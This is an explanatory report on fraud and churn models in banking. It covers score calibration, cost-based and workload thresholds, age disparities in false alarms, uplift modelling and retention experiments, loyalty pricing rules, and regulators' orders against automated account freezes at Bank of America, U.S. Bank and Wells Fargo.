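If a model is calibrated, about 30 of every 1,000 payments it scores at 0.03 should be fraudulent. Calibration is separate from ranking. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a model that gives every payment a score of 0.001 is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish fraudulent payments from legitimate ones. Dividing all of a good model's scores by ten leaves its ranking and AUC unchanged, but the scores are no longer the probabilities the formula requires.

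Rebalancing the training data is a common cause of poor calibration. If a bank trains a model on equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate payments when only one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, the model's odds of fraud will be 999 times too high. A payment with a one in 1,000 chance of being fraudulent will score 50%, and a score of 3.8% will correspond to a true chance of about one in 25,000. A bank that applied the 3.8% threshold to these scores would stop payments that were 25 times less likely than average to be fraudulent, even if the model ranked every payment correctly.

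*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) measured this damage on five datasets. Randomly discarding majority cases did the most harm, and the harm grew steeply with imbalance. SMOTE did much less. The correction for a changed outcome rate, described earlier for drift, repairs scores after random discarding but not after SMOTE, because the artificial cases change what frauds look like as well as how common they are. Elkan's recommendation avoids the problem by training the model on the original data and applying the costs afterwards. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) calls this thresholding and contrasts it with methods that build the costs into training by reweighting or resampling.

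Keeping the costs out of training also makes them easier to change. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that calibration makes it clear how to adjust a threshold when costs or base rates change. A bank that decides to count harm to customers can raise its threshold from 3.8% to 19.4% without retraining. However, the scores must be reliable at both thresholds, and a model tuned for a single threshold may be badly wrong at others.

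Several methods adjust scores after training, using cases set aside for the purpose. Isotonic regression replaces each score with an observed frequency and never assigns a lower probability to a higher score. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, and temperature scaling divides all the log-odds by one number.

Roy compared these methods in the October 2026 audit of the fictional telecoms churn table, using expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed rates across bands of predictions. Isotonic regression was the best default, with the lowest error on four of five models over 15 random seeds. On CatBoost, a gradient-boosting program, it cut the error from 11.3 percentage points to 3.3, while temperature scaling left it at 11.6. Roy's explanation is that class weighting had pushed the scores towards both extremes, which temperature scaling cannot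 correct because it adjusts only a single number. Two of the five comparisons were nearly tied, including the one that isotonic regression lost.

Even the lowest calibration errors were around three percentage points. That may be tolerable when a quarter of customers leave, but it would be far too large when one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. A bank therefore needs to check calibration close to its threshold as well as on average.

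### The cheapest threshold for a retention offer

Roy also calculated the cheapest threshold for offering customers an incentive to stay. Each missed leaver cost 24 months of that customer's charges, and each flagged customer cost $50, whether or not they would have left. Over five random seeds, the cheapest threshold was between 0.04 and 0.07, which Roy describes as five to ten times lower than the one that maximised F1. The average saving was $77,646 per 1,000 customers. The figures for one seed, with 1,409 test customers, were as follows.

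| Threshold | Recall | Precision | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (default) | 50.5% | 65.4% | $311,496 |
| 0.38 (highest F1) | 67.9% | 58.3% | $213,283 |
| 0.04 (lowest cost) | 98.7% | 35.3% | $59,300 |

F1 is the wrong metric for choosing a threshold here because it ignores the cost of each mistake. Failing to flag a customer who left cost about $1,600 on average in this test, so an offer would break even when the probability of leaving was about 3%. The somewhat higher thresholds may reflect imperfect calibration, since the cost run used Platt scaling, which had made this model less accurate.

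However, the recall and precision imply that the cheapest threshold flags about 1,045 of the 1,409 customers. Sending the offer to every customer would have cost $70,450, so most of the saving comes from making far more offers, and the model's ranking adds only about $11,000.

The result also depends on the generous assumption that every offer succeeds, since the calculation counts a flagged leaver as costing only $50. If the offer kept one leaver in five, it would be worth making only to customers whose chance of leaving was above about 16%. Roy also counts all charges as profit, and a lower value for each customer would raise the threshold further. The data describe fictional telecoms customers, so they are of little help in finding the right figure for a bank.

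### Thresholds set by workload

When staff have to review every alert, the bank may choose its threshold based on how many alerts they can handle. If analysts can clear 3,000 alerts per million payments, the bank ranks the payments from highest to lowest score and flags the top 0.3%. The score of the 3,000th payment becomes the threshold.

This also implies a judgement about costs. Suppose that payment has a 10% chance of being fraudulent. If the bank flags nothing less likely to be fraud, it acts as if a missed fraud cost nine times as much as a false alarm, but with the example's costs of €500 and €20, it costs 25 times as much. Flagging one more payment like it would save €50 in expected fraud and add €18 in expected false-alarm costs, a gain of €32. If an analyst costs €300 a day and clears 50 alerts, each review costs €6, so the bank should hire more analysts. But if the bank counts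 €100 of harm to the customer from a false alarm, flagging that extra payment does more harm than good, and the bank no longer has a reason to hire.

A bank can also set a target for the false-alarm rate, which largely determines the workload because nearly all payments are legitimate. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) converts raw scores so that each threshold corresponds to a known false-alarm rate, which lets a bank install a new model without a sudden jump in alerts. In a test on the European card file with a target of 0.01%, 13 of 139,315 legitimate payments held back for testing crossed the threshold, close to the expected 14. With a target of 0.1%, the model caught 83% of the fraud.

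The weakness of a fixed workload is that fraud varies much more than staffing does. During an attack, the most suspicious payments fill the analysts' queue, the threshold rises, and the bank lets through payments it would have stopped the day before. Automatic declines, however, take up no analyst time, so the workload doesn't limit how many honest customers the bank turns away.

### False alarms by age

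False alarms can also affect some groups more than others. One British payment firm told Frontier Economics that it concentrates its checks on people who are less comfortable with technology and on elderly customers with large balances. That may protect the customers most likely to be defrauded, but it also means honest older customers face more delays.

The main public data for studying such gaps are the Bank Account Fraud datasets, which Jesus and colleagues published in 2022. They started with eight months of online account applications to a large consumer bank. To protect applicants' privacy, they kept 30 features, added random noise, and grouped ages and incomes into bands. They then trained a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network learns to produce artificial records that another cannot distinguish from real ones. They used its output to build six datasets of a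 million applications each, a base version and five variants with different biases.

In the base version, about 1.8% of applications from people over 50 are fraudulent, compared with 0.9% of the rest. Jesus and colleagues suggest that criminals prefer to impersonate older people because banks give them larger credit lines. Honest older applicants may look suspicious because criminals impersonate people their age.

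Jesus and colleagues trained 100 gradient-boosted models on each dataset without any fairness correction, using a threshold that flagged 5% of honest applicants overall. A flag means that the bank refuses the account. On the base version, the most accurate models flagged honest applicants over 50 more than three times as often as younger ones. Over-50s made up 23% of applicants, so this works out at roughly 11% of honest older applicants and 3% of honest younger ones.

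Different fraud rates do not explain the whole pattern. When Jesus and colleagues made the two groups' fraud rates equal, many models became fairer. But when they widened the difference until one group's rate was nearly five times the other's, the gap in false alarms stayed about the same, which surprised them.

Later attempts to close the gap have had mixed results. *Fair for a few* (Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues, 2025) found that three untreated models flagged older applicants 16 to 53 times as often as younger ones. The two highest ratios rest on very few flags because they came from models that caught almost no fraud. Rebalancing the training data by both age and fraud reduced the ratios for standard models to 1.1–1.3.

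These ratios count all flags, including correct ones. In Yalcin and colleagues' training data, fraud was about 3.5 times as common in the older group, so even a perfect model would have a ratio of about 3.5. Their reported precision of about 77% is impossible at a 1.1% fraud rate given their recall and accuracy, which suggests that they balanced the test data as well.

*Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness* (2026) tested a training method meant to keep a score from depending on the applicant's age. The method generally reduced one neural network's bias on every fairness measure, but "significant residual bias remains".

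### Why equal false-alarm rates and equal precision conflict

Some of the difficulty is mathematical. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a study of scores that predict reoffending, gives an identity that holds for any model. With q for precision, r for recall, f now for the false-alarm rate and p for a group's fraud rate, it is

f = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − q)/q] × r.

This is the precision formula from the first section, rearranged. Suppose a model has 10% precision and 50% recall in both age groups. With fraud rates of 1.8% and 0.9%, its false-alarm rate must be 8.2% for older applicants and 4.1% for younger ones. To make both precision and the false-alarm rate equal across the two groups, the bank would have to catch about twice as large a share of the fraud among younger applicants, say 80% compared with 40%. Criminals would then have even more reason to impersonate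 older people. A model can avoid this conflict only if it raises no false alarms and misses no fraud.

The identity also helps to interpret the gap that Jesus and colleagues measured, in which false-alarm rates differed by a factor of more than three. The difference in fraud rates accounts for a factor of about two, so the rest must come from higher recall or lower precision for older applicants. Higher recall would at least give older people more protection from impersonation, but lower precision would mean that the bank was refusing them on weaker evidence.

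Philosophers and statisticians disagree about whether unequal false-alarm rates are unfair in themselves. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that unequal rates follow from different base rates and do not show that anyone faced an unfair risk of error. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) adds that a group's rate can fall without any benefit to its members. If many obviously honest older people applied for accounts, the false-alarm rate for older applicants would drop, though the bank would refuse as many honest people as before. These are good reasons not to judge a model by this rate alone, but they leave open whether a bank should accept that honest older applicants are three times as likely to be refused an account.

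*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests choosing the measure according to what a flag leads to. Equal shares of missed cases across groups may matter most when a test triggers a second look, while equal false-alarm rates may matter most when the decision is whether to detain someone. Refusing an account is closer to detention, which is why Jesus and colleagues compared false alarms.

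A bank can close the gap in false-alarm rates without helping the group with the higher rate. In a simulation of 20,000 people, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* made two groups' rates equal, at about 27%, by lowering the threshold for the group with the lower rate. The model then wrongly flagged more people in that group, and nobody in the other group was better off. A bank could help older applicants more by collecting better evidence before it refuses them, for example by checking an identity document, because higher precision at the same recall means fewer false alarms.

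## Churn scores and the effect of trying to keep a customer

Gregory (2018), in *Predicting Customer Churn*, describes a forecasting contest that used data from a music-streaming service. Subscribers counted as churned if they did not renew within 30 days of their subscription's expiry. A current account has no expiry date, so the date a customer leaves depends on how the bank defines leaving.

Suppose a customer's salary starts going to another bank in March. The customer moves €18,000 of €20,000 in savings in May, makes a last card payment in late June and closes the account in November. The customer churns in November if the bank defines churn as closing the account, in late September if it means 90 days without activity, and in May if it means a balance that falls by more than half. A model trained on closures may well look more accurate than models trained on the other two definitions,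 because four idle months are an excellent sign that an account is about to close, but by then the bank has almost no business left to keep.

### Financial fragmentation

*Beyond Churn* (Chopra, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses records from the Royal Bank of Canada to try to predict financial fragmentation, an event that comes before churn. In fragmentation, a customer's money or activity spreads to other institutions while the relationship with the bank stays open. A customer counts as fragmenting if at least one transfer or investment, of any amount and for any reason, goes to an outside institution in the 90 days after a monthly snapshot.

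The dataset holds 595,220 monthly customer records with 346 inputs each. Chopra and colleagues trained gradient-boosted trees on January to March 2025, left out April to June, and tested them on July to September. The three-month buffer avoids the overlap between label periods described earlier. An outflow followed 7,893 of the 149,619 test records, or 5.3%. The model flagged 6,859 records, 5,924 of them correctly, for a precision of 86.4% and a recall of 75.1%. The highest-scoring 5% of records included nearly four fifths of those followed by an outflow.

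Those are strong figures, but Chopra and colleagues randomly split the July to September data into validation and test halves, and used the validation half to choose the model's settings and threshold. The test therefore measures performance in the same months the model was tuned for, and the model could perform worse in the next quarter.

The target also includes many small transfers. About 31% of the test records with an outflow involved less than $500 in total, and only 12% involved $12,500 or more. The strongest predictors were how many outside institutions the customer had sent money to in the past three and six months, so the model partly identifies people who habitually send money out. A customer who pays $50 a month into a brokerage account elsewhere would count as a correct prediction every month without ever leaving the bank. A bank considering such a model should compare it with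 a simple rule that flags everyone who sent money out last quarter.

The bank's system decides whom to investigate first by multiplying the predicted probability of an outflow by its predicted size. A 90% chance of losing $50,000 scores $45,000, far above the $4,750 for a 95% chance of losing $5,000. The product is useful for ranking but should not be read as a dollar forecast, because Chopra and colleagues did not test calibration and the part of the model that predicts amounts recognised only 39% of the outflows in the largest band.

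They also warn that feature importance does not reveal causes. Sending money to many institutions predicts further outflows, but they call trying to reduce that number for its own sake "nonsensical". The customer may want a better rate, a product the bank doesn't sell, or just an account at a second bank. The researchers also had no data from controlled outreach, so their model can rank customers by how likely they are to move money, but not by how likely a call is to make them stay.

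### Risk and uplift

The quantity missing from such a model is uplift, the change in a customer's chance of staying that an offer causes:

uplift = P(stay | offer) − P(stay | no offer).

Both probabilities refer to the same customer under two different decisions by the bank. The bank can't take them directly from the results of past campaigns, because it probably made its offers to customers who already looked likely to leave.

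If the customers in the training data received no offers, a churn score estimates p, the chance of leaving without one. That fixes only the second term, and so sets limits on the uplift:

−(1 − p) ≤ uplift ≤ p.

An offer to a customer with a 3% chance of leaving can raise the chance of staying by at most three percentage points. The possible gain is much larger for a customer with a 70% chance of leaving, but the score doesn't predict whether an offer would produce it.

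Four customers illustrate the difference. Ana moved her salary to another bank a year ago and has been meaning to close her account. Ben may be about to emigrate. Carla is comparing savings rates. Dev has his salary, mortgage and bills with the bank.

| Customer | Chance of leaving without an offer | Chance of leaving with an offer | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% | 80% | −10 points |
| Ben | 60% | 60% | 0 |
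| Carla | 40% | 15% | +25 points |
| Dev | 5% | 5% | 0 |

With no offers, the bank expects to lose 1.75 of the four customers. If it can make two offers and follows the churn scores, it calls Ana and Ben. The call reminds Ana to close her account, and the expected loss rises to 1.85. If the bank calls only Carla, the expected loss is 1.5. Following the scores increases the loss even though the churn model's probabilities are all exactly right, because Ana is both the most likely to leave and the worst person to call.

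*Machine Learning Prescriptive Canvas for Optimizing Business Outcomes* (2022) calls customers like Ana "sleeping dogs". It adds that a predictive model would be the best choice for a retention desk judged by how many of the customers it contacts stay. In the example, such a desk should call Dev, who has a 95% chance of staying whether or not anyone contacts him.

An offer with a positive uplift can still lose money. If keeping a customer is worth V to the bank and the offer costs c, the offer is profitable when uplift × V is greater than c. If an offer costs €50 and has an uplift of ten percentage points, the bank gains €150 on average from a customer worth €2,000 and loses €20 on one worth €300. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* therefore ranks customers by the offer's effect on both churn and later cash flows, minus its cost. Its training method also penalises errors more heavily when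 more money depends on the customer.

To estimate uplift, a bank must make the offer to a random selection of customers. It can then train one model on those who received the offer and another on those who did not, and subtract one prediction from the other for each new customer. Other methods use a single model with the offer as an input, or a forest of decision trees built to directly identify groups whose responses to the offer differ.

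### Experiments with real customers

Outreach did serious harm in a trial at a South American mobile phone company. Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher (2016), in *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*, studied 64,147 customers who would have saved money on a plan with a higher monthly fee. The company called 54,089 of them, chosen at random, to recommend a better plan and offer $15 of extra credit a month for three months. It did not call the other 10,058.

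Over the next three months, 10.0% of the customers assigned to a call left, compared with 6.4% of those who received no call. Across the called group, that difference of 3.6 points comes to about 1,950 additional departures, while only 828 customers accepted the offer.

A fair test of the campaign compares everyone the company tried to persuade with the group that received no calls. Counting only the customers who accepted the offer would make the campaign look successful, because 5.9% of them left, slightly fewer than in the group without calls. But these customers had selected themselves and were probably less inclined to leave in the first place. Among those who turned the offer down, 10.1% left.

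Ascarza and colleagues propose that the calls broke a habit by showing customers who had never thought about switching that it was easy. Some may then have looked at competitors. As evidence, 8.2% of the customers who rejected the offer still changed plan within the company, compared with 6.5% of those who got no call, and a difference remained after the researchers adjusted for who tends to reject such offers. They also propose that the call drew attention to past overspending. Churn rose by 4.6 percentage points among customers whose use was already falling, compared with 2.4 among the rest. The researchers could not see whether anybody who left had joined a rival.

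The company chose these customers based on their spending rather than their churn scores, so the trial shows that outreach can backfire but doesn't test targeting by risk. *Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018) tests this with two more experiments. According to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for Retention Futility* (2023), in one, a North American membership organisation added a gift to some of its renewal letters. In the other, a phone company in the Middle East sent texts offering customers extra credit if they topped up.

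Ascarza used random forests to estimate each customer's response from the randomised data. Choosing customers by their estimated response instead of their risk would have lowered churn by between 4.1 and 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, targeting the customers most likely to leave would have raised churn. These results were calculated from customers who had been assigned at random, and the firms did not run the two targeting rules as competing campaigns.

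None of these three experiments took place at a bank. Moving a current account means redirecting a salary and regular payments, which takes more effort than dropping a phone plan, so a call may do less damage. An instant-access savings account is much easier to leave, so the phone companies' experience is probably a better guide there.

The closest evidence to retail banking comes from *Why you should stop predicting customer churn and start using uplift modeling* (Devriendt, Berrevoets and Verbeke, 2021). It compares churn models with uplift models on retention data from the financial industry, which the published code labels "ING", the name of a Dutch bank. The uplift models performed better and made the campaigns more profitable. The paper measures the maximum profit a campaign could make, so it assumes that the bank contacts the most profitable number of customers, which the bank would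 have to estimate in advance.

Newer trials are less decisive. *Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (Sapru, 2025) describes a randomised test of retention messages at an online shopping subscription service. The service had been targeting everyone below a fixed retention score, about 35% of customers. Those with very low scores responded badly to the messages, as Ana does in the example. An uplift model selected only 6.5% of customers.

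Sapru estimated the new policy's effect by taking the customers whose random assignment matched it and weighting them to represent all customers. One version of the calculation gives retention of 95.8% under the new policy and 92.4% under the old rule, a gain of 3.4 points. A second version, which divides by the total of the weights, gives 93.4% and 93.0%, a gain of 0.4 points. Most of the larger gain therefore comes from weights that didn't add up to the number of customers, so the smaller figure is safer. Sapru does not report how many customers took part, so even the smaller gain could be noise.

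In *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026), a job-matching platform adjusted its recommendations to keep more users. The estimated odds of churn fell, but the result was statistically inconclusive. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) supports Ascarza's conclusion more clearly, using a non-commercial trial that reminded students to renew their financial aid applications. Sending reminders first to the students least likely to apply did significantly worse than choosing students by the estimated effect of a reminder.

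### The case for a plain churn score

A bank can check a churn score against which customers left, but it can't check an uplift estimate for any single customer. It has to compare groups of customers instead, and it needs large groups to detect small effects.

Suppose 5% of customers leave in a quarter and an offer reduces that to 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the bank needs about 6,700 customers in each group, or 13,500 in total. A trial of that size measures only the average effect. Detecting a difference of one percentage point in the effect between two halves of the customer base takes about four times as many customers, roughly 54,000. A model that distinguishes dozens of types of customers requires a far larger trial, and while the trial runs, the bank withholds the offer from people it might have kept.

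Even very large experiments can give noisy results for small groups. *Policy Learning with Weak Signals* (2026) reports a test of changes to a recommendation system with about 20 million users. When the researchers divided the users into 100 groups, the raw estimates were very noisy, but smoothing them produced a usable pattern. The change worked best for newer, highly engaged users. In a second experiment with a different change, long-standing and less engaged users responded most. Uplift depends on the offer as much as on the customer, so a bank that replaces a fee waiver with a better savings rate may have to run its experiment again, though it can keep using the same churn score.

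An uplift model can sort large numbers of people into useful groups even when its estimates for individuals are unreliable. *A Large-Scale Empirical Comparison of Meta-Learners and Causal Forests* (2026) tested several methods on advertising data and classed 98% of its individual estimates as uncertain. In a simulated campaign, contacting the 20% of people with the highest estimates was still 3.9 times as efficient as contacting people at random. However, advertising to strangers is a different problem from retention, and random selection is easier to beat than a good churn score.

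Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, give another reason to use simpler models. A bank only needs to know whether an effect is large enough to justify the offer, not its exact size. If the offer is profitable above eight points of uplift and the true figure is ten, an estimate of 30 leads to the right decision, while a more accurate estimate of seven leads to the wrong one. A score that predicts the outcome can serve as a proxy for the effect, and it may contain less random error because banks have far more ordinary records than experimental ones. *Uplift vs. predictive modeling* (2023) confirms in simulations that predictive models can still outperform uplift models under some conditions, depending on factors such as how much information the inputs give about the outcome and how variable the estimates are.

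The argument holds when risk and uplift rise together. If an offer persuades one in five would-be leavers to stay, regardless of their risk, then a customer with churn probability p has an uplift of 0.2p, and ranking by risk gives the same order as ranking by uplift. The argument fails when the customers most likely to leave are also the hardest to persuade, or the most easily reminded by the offer that they could leave. Accuracy on a churn benchmark doesn't show which case applies, even when leakage hasn't inflated it.

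A bank can test whether its retention offer works on customers with high churn scores without building an uplift model. It can take the 10,000 customers with the highest scores, withhold the offer from a random half, and compare how many leave in each half. If about 30% of the customers leave, the measured difference in departure rates will be accurate to within about 1.8 percentage points, which is enough to detect harm on the scale of the South American trial. A more accurate churn model will not help if the offer doesn't work for this group, but if it does, the bank has some justification for continuing to use the churn score.

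### Customers who are unlikely to leave

Making fewer wasted offers can harm customers, which the comparison has so far ignored. An offer to Dev is wasted only from the bank's point of view. Suppose he and Carla each have €20,000 in savings, and the bank pays her 3% interest because she might leave and him 1% because he won't. Dev earns €400 a year less than Carla because he is a reliable customer. This is a loyalty penalty, and a better uplift model lets the bank target it more precisely, since the model is better at identifying people who would stay on worse terms.

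A bank that had to pay everyone the same rate would probably choose one between its current rates rather than 3%, so part of Dev's gain would come at Carla's expense. Economists often defend different prices by arguing that customers who shop around keep competition alive. The objection is that staying with a bank is poor evidence of satisfaction. Some people don't switch because they are ill, busy or unaware of better rates, and a model that predicts loyalty will identify them along with satisfied customers.

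Britain has already banned one version of this practice in home and motor insurance. In a market study completed in 2020, the FCA found that insurers raised premiums at successive renewals and aimed the increases at customers they thought less likely to switch. It estimated that six million policyholders were paying high prices in 2018 and would have saved £1.2 billion by paying the average for their risk. Insurers may still predict who will leave, but since January 2022 they may not quote a renewing customer more than they would quote the same person as a new customer through the same sales channel.

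The ban doesn't cover savings, where the FCA has been less strict. It found that older easy-access accounts tended to pay less than new ones, and in January 2020 it proposed that each provider pay a single rate on all easy-access accounts after at most a year. It did not bring that rule into force, but in 2023 it told the providers with the lowest rates to explain how they offered fair value under the Consumer Duty, a general obligation to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. A British bank may therefore pay a long-standing saver less than a new one, but it must be able to justify the rate.

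EU law concentrates on disclosure. A trader selling to consumers at a distance must tell them if it used automated decision-making to personalise the price, and since June 2026 this has included financial services. From November 2026, EU consumer credit rules also require lenders to tell people when a personalised offer is based on automated processing of their data. Neither duty prohibits individual prices. Both apply when the bank makes an offer or signs a contract, so they probably do little for a saver whose bank never offers anything better.

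The United States has no general federal ban on individual pricing. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex or age, but it covers credit, not deposit interest, and a low chance of leaving is not a protected ground. Since November 2025, New York has required many businesses to disclose when an algorithm has set a price using the customer's personal data. The law exempts financial institutions subject to federal financial privacy rules, including most banks.

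The evidence that banks use churn scores to withhold good terms is weak. McKinsey's *Deposits* says many banks run targeted campaigns to win and keep deposits, with rewards such as cash back or preferential rates. Simon-Kucher's *Smarter marketing* (2026) advises banks to cut back on promotional rates offered to all customers, and advertises a gain of 0.12 to 0.18 percentage points in net interest margin, the gap between what a bank earns on its money and what it pays for it. Both firms have consulting services to sell. Their material shows that banks have a motive and that some target their offers, but not that banks use churn scores to decide who gets a worse rate. According to Chopra and colleagues, the Royal Bank of Canada's model does not change prices.

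The FCA's findings on older savings accounts are better evidence of a loyalty penalty, but a bank can produce one without any model, by launching a new account with a good rate and letting the old one fall behind. Insurance is the only one of these markets where a regulator has reported that firms aimed price increases at the customers they expected to stay. If a bank went from using its churn model to rank customers for a phone call to using it to set their savings rates, it would also find it harder to convince supervisors that the model is not material. Somebody could check whether any bank sets rates this way only by comparing the rates paid to customers with similar balances and equally old accounts but different churn scores. Customers can't make that comparison because they don't see their scores.

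## Decisions nobody reviews

When a bank acts on a model's score, it can fail to check the individual case, the model, or the purpose for which it uses the model, even if it checks the other two. For example, a bank that has tested its churn model only for choosing which customers to call has not checked whether the model is suitable for setting savings rates, even if a manager approves every rate. Saying that a bank reviews its decisions therefore means little unless the bank specifies what it reviews.

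### The case, the model and the purpose

A case goes unreviewed when the bank acts before anyone has looked at it. For example, the bank has no time to show the €600 phone purchase from the first section to an analyst before declining it. The model may still be well tested, and may have been tested for this very use. Declining without review is usually reasonable, since the customer can confirm the purchase in the app or pay with another card.

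A model is unreviewed when nobody but its builders has checked how well it works. Suppose an analyst phones the cardholder before every block, and the bank uses the model only as its builders intended. Overnight, the model retrains automatically on data with a broken country field and starts giving foreign purchases low scores. The analysts may decide every case in their queue correctly, but they miss the foreign fraud because it scores too low to reach them.

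A new use of a model goes unreviewed when nobody asks whether a score good enough for one action is good enough for another. Suppose a bank has tested a model for declining purchases at the 3.8% threshold. It then starts freezing accounts at the same threshold, with an analyst confirming that each payment looks suspicious. Somebody has checked the model and each case, but nobody has checked whether the threshold suits freezes. It was set on the assumption that a false alarm costs €20. If a wrongful freeze does €500 of harm, as much as a missed fraud, the bank should freeze an account only when fraud is more likely than not.

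### Bank of America's fraud filter

During the pandemic, Bank of America paid unemployment benefits onto prepaid debit cards for 12 US states, including California. The *Consent Order* (2022) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, describes how the bank dealt with cardholders who reported payments they had not made. The order is a binding settlement, which Bank of America accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

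Until late September 2020, the bank's staff could investigate such a report by comparing the payment's location with the cardholder's home and habits, watching cash-machine footage, or contacting the cardholder. Reports surged that summer, and the CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement* acknowledges that the surge included a great deal of fraud. Some reports came from eligible cardholders whose money had been stolen, and others came from criminals who had collected benefits and then filed false claims to get more money.

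On 28 September, the bank began running all these reports through an automated filter with three indicators, which the CFPB does not name. If a report met any one of them, the bank automatically decided that no error had occurred and usually froze the account. Acting on any single indicator makes false alarms more likely. If each indicator wrongly flagged 5% of honest reports, independently of the others, the filter would wrongly flag about 14%.

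A victim who triggered the filter lost access to their remaining benefits as well as the stolen money, and the bank would not accept new benefit payments into the frozen account. Cardholders went weeks, and in some cases months, without benefits, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or car repossession.

The CFPB found that the bank knew, or should have known, that the filter would reject some genuine claims. In an internal presentation that September, staff wrote that determining fraud would require "a detailed review of specific accounts, which given the volume, is unmanageable". The bank still relied solely on the filter to decide claims from more than 100,000 cardholders until 8 June 2021. It denied about 188,000 claims from people the CFPB counts as wrongly rejected by the filter.

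If each investigation took an hour, those 188,000 claims would have occupied about 150 full-time staff for the eight months. The real workload would have been larger, because the dishonest claims would have needed investigating too. Hiring and training that many people during a pandemic would have been hard, but a bank with $2.5 trillion in assets could have afforded it.

The clearest failure is that nobody reviewed individual cases, but there are signs of the other two failures as well. From 4 October to 2 December 2020, the bank's system did not freeze flagged accounts as intended, and the bank froze them only around 17 December, after discovering the fault. The fault lasted two months, which suggests that nobody was comparing the filter's flags with the resulting freezes. Somebody needed to monitor the three indicators, even if supervisors might not call them a model.

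Around the time it introduced the filter, the bank also applied it to more than 11,000 Californian claims that it had already investigated and paid, and took the money back. Until at least December 2021, the bank corrected a reversal only if the cardholder asked it to reconsider.

A customer's appeal is the last chance for someone to review a case. Until March 2021, Californians with frozen accounts generally had to prove their identity to the state's Employment Development Department, which resolved only 1% of incoming calls in August 2020. The bank made an exception only for hardship complaints that reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer or the media. From 18 March, it blocked cards instead of freezing accounts, so cardholders could verify their identity directly with the bank.

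The bank had to pay penalties of $100 million to the CFPB and $125 million to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC (2022) also found deficiencies in the programme's risk management and internal controls. The bank had to pay affected cardholders the value of the claims it had wrongly denied, add a lump sum for the harm of losing access to their money, and let them seek more through an individual review. The CFPB estimated the redress at hundreds of millions of dollars.

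The CFPB also barred the bank from denying claims or freezing accounts on these cards solely because of an automated filter. The bank could still use a filter to decide which claims to investigate first, which is probably how it should have used this one. US law already required the bank to investigate disputed payments.

The OCC ended its order in June 2026 (Reg Report, *OCC bars 2 from banking work; terminates 3 previous orders of enforcement*, 2026), but the argument over the filter continues in court. Altshuler Berzon, a law firm representing cardholders, says that a federal judge refused on 18 August 2026 to decide the main claims in the bank's favour without a trial. *Bank of America to face trial over California EDD debit card fraud* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 Californians are involved. *BofA Says Fraud Findings Doom Calif. Benefit Card Classes* (Perera, 2026)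 reported in June the bank's argument that new evidence of benefits fraud makes it impossible to try the cardholders' claims together. That evidence would also be relevant to the filter's precision.

### Freezes at U.S. Bank and Wells Fargo

U.S. Bank ran a similar card programme for at least 19 states. In the summer of 2020 it introduced new criteria for freezing accounts and froze those of tens of thousands of people who were entitled to benefits. In its *Consent Order* (2023), the CFPB objected that honest cardholders had no adequate way to get their accounts back, but it did not find the criteria themselves unlawful. U.S. Bank, too, accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

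Call-centre staff told many of them to fax an identity document, a Social Security card and a tax document, and the bank rejected some of the faxes as illegible. It introduced a phone app for verifying identity, but half of the submissions were failing in December 2020. It also kept freezing the accounts of people who had already proved who they were. Eligible cardholders whose accounts were frozen between August and November 2020 waited an average of a month or longer to regain access.

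If the bank had fed records of successful identity checks back into its fraud controls, it could have avoided freezing the same people twice and learned which freeze criteria flagged the largest number of honest cardholders.

The CFPB ordered the bank to pay a $15 million penalty and $5.7 million to harmed customers, PYMNTS reported. Bloomberg Law's *U.S. Bancorp Fined $36 Million for Frozen Unemployment Accounts* reports a separate $15 million penalty from the OCC. The bank replied that its card programme had grown by nearly 4,000% during the pandemic, which explains the backlog better than it explains the repeated freezes.

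Wells Fargo froze far more accounts, and did so in ordinary times. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022), an automated system picked out accounts with suspicious deposits "for employee review". From at least 2011 until October 2016, the bank typically froze the entire account and the customer's other accounts if it believed a deposit was fraudulent. Customers lost access to their money for at least two weeks on average, until the bank closed the accounts and returned the balance. More than a million customers were due over $160 million, or about $160 each. Wells Fargo also neither admitted nor denied the findings.

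In its press release, the CFPB blamed a "faulty automated filter", but the wording of the order suggests that employees had some part in the decisions. The CFPB does not describe how thoroughly they checked each case. Even a careful check would have left the customer with a frozen account, because the bank's usual response to a bad deposit was disproportionate. Consistent with this, the CFPB required the bank to hold only the suspect deposit, or use another lesser restraint, when that was reasonable and enough to prevent further fraud. Reviewing the purpose of the freezes could have helped nearly all of the honest customers, whereas more case reviews would have helped only some.

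### What enforcement records can show

The three orders show that large banks have wrongly cut off many customers, and they describe how it happened in detail that banks rarely publish. They do not show how common such failures are. Enforcement records also have selective labels, because the public learns of a failure only if a regulator investigates it and brings a case. Two of the three cases also concern a pandemic benefit card programme that grew suddenly and served people with little other money.

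The orders also lack the figures needed to judge the systems. The CFPB counts people whom Bank of America wrongly rejected, but not the dishonest claims that the filter correctly stopped, so nobody can calculate the filter's precision from the order. The number of affected people measures harm more reliably than it measures error rates. Because the banks settled, no court tested the findings before the CFPB published them.

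Years can pass between the conduct and the public record of it. Wells Fargo stopped its practice in 2016, and the order came in December 2022. If a bank made the same mistake today, the public might not learn of it until the 2030s.

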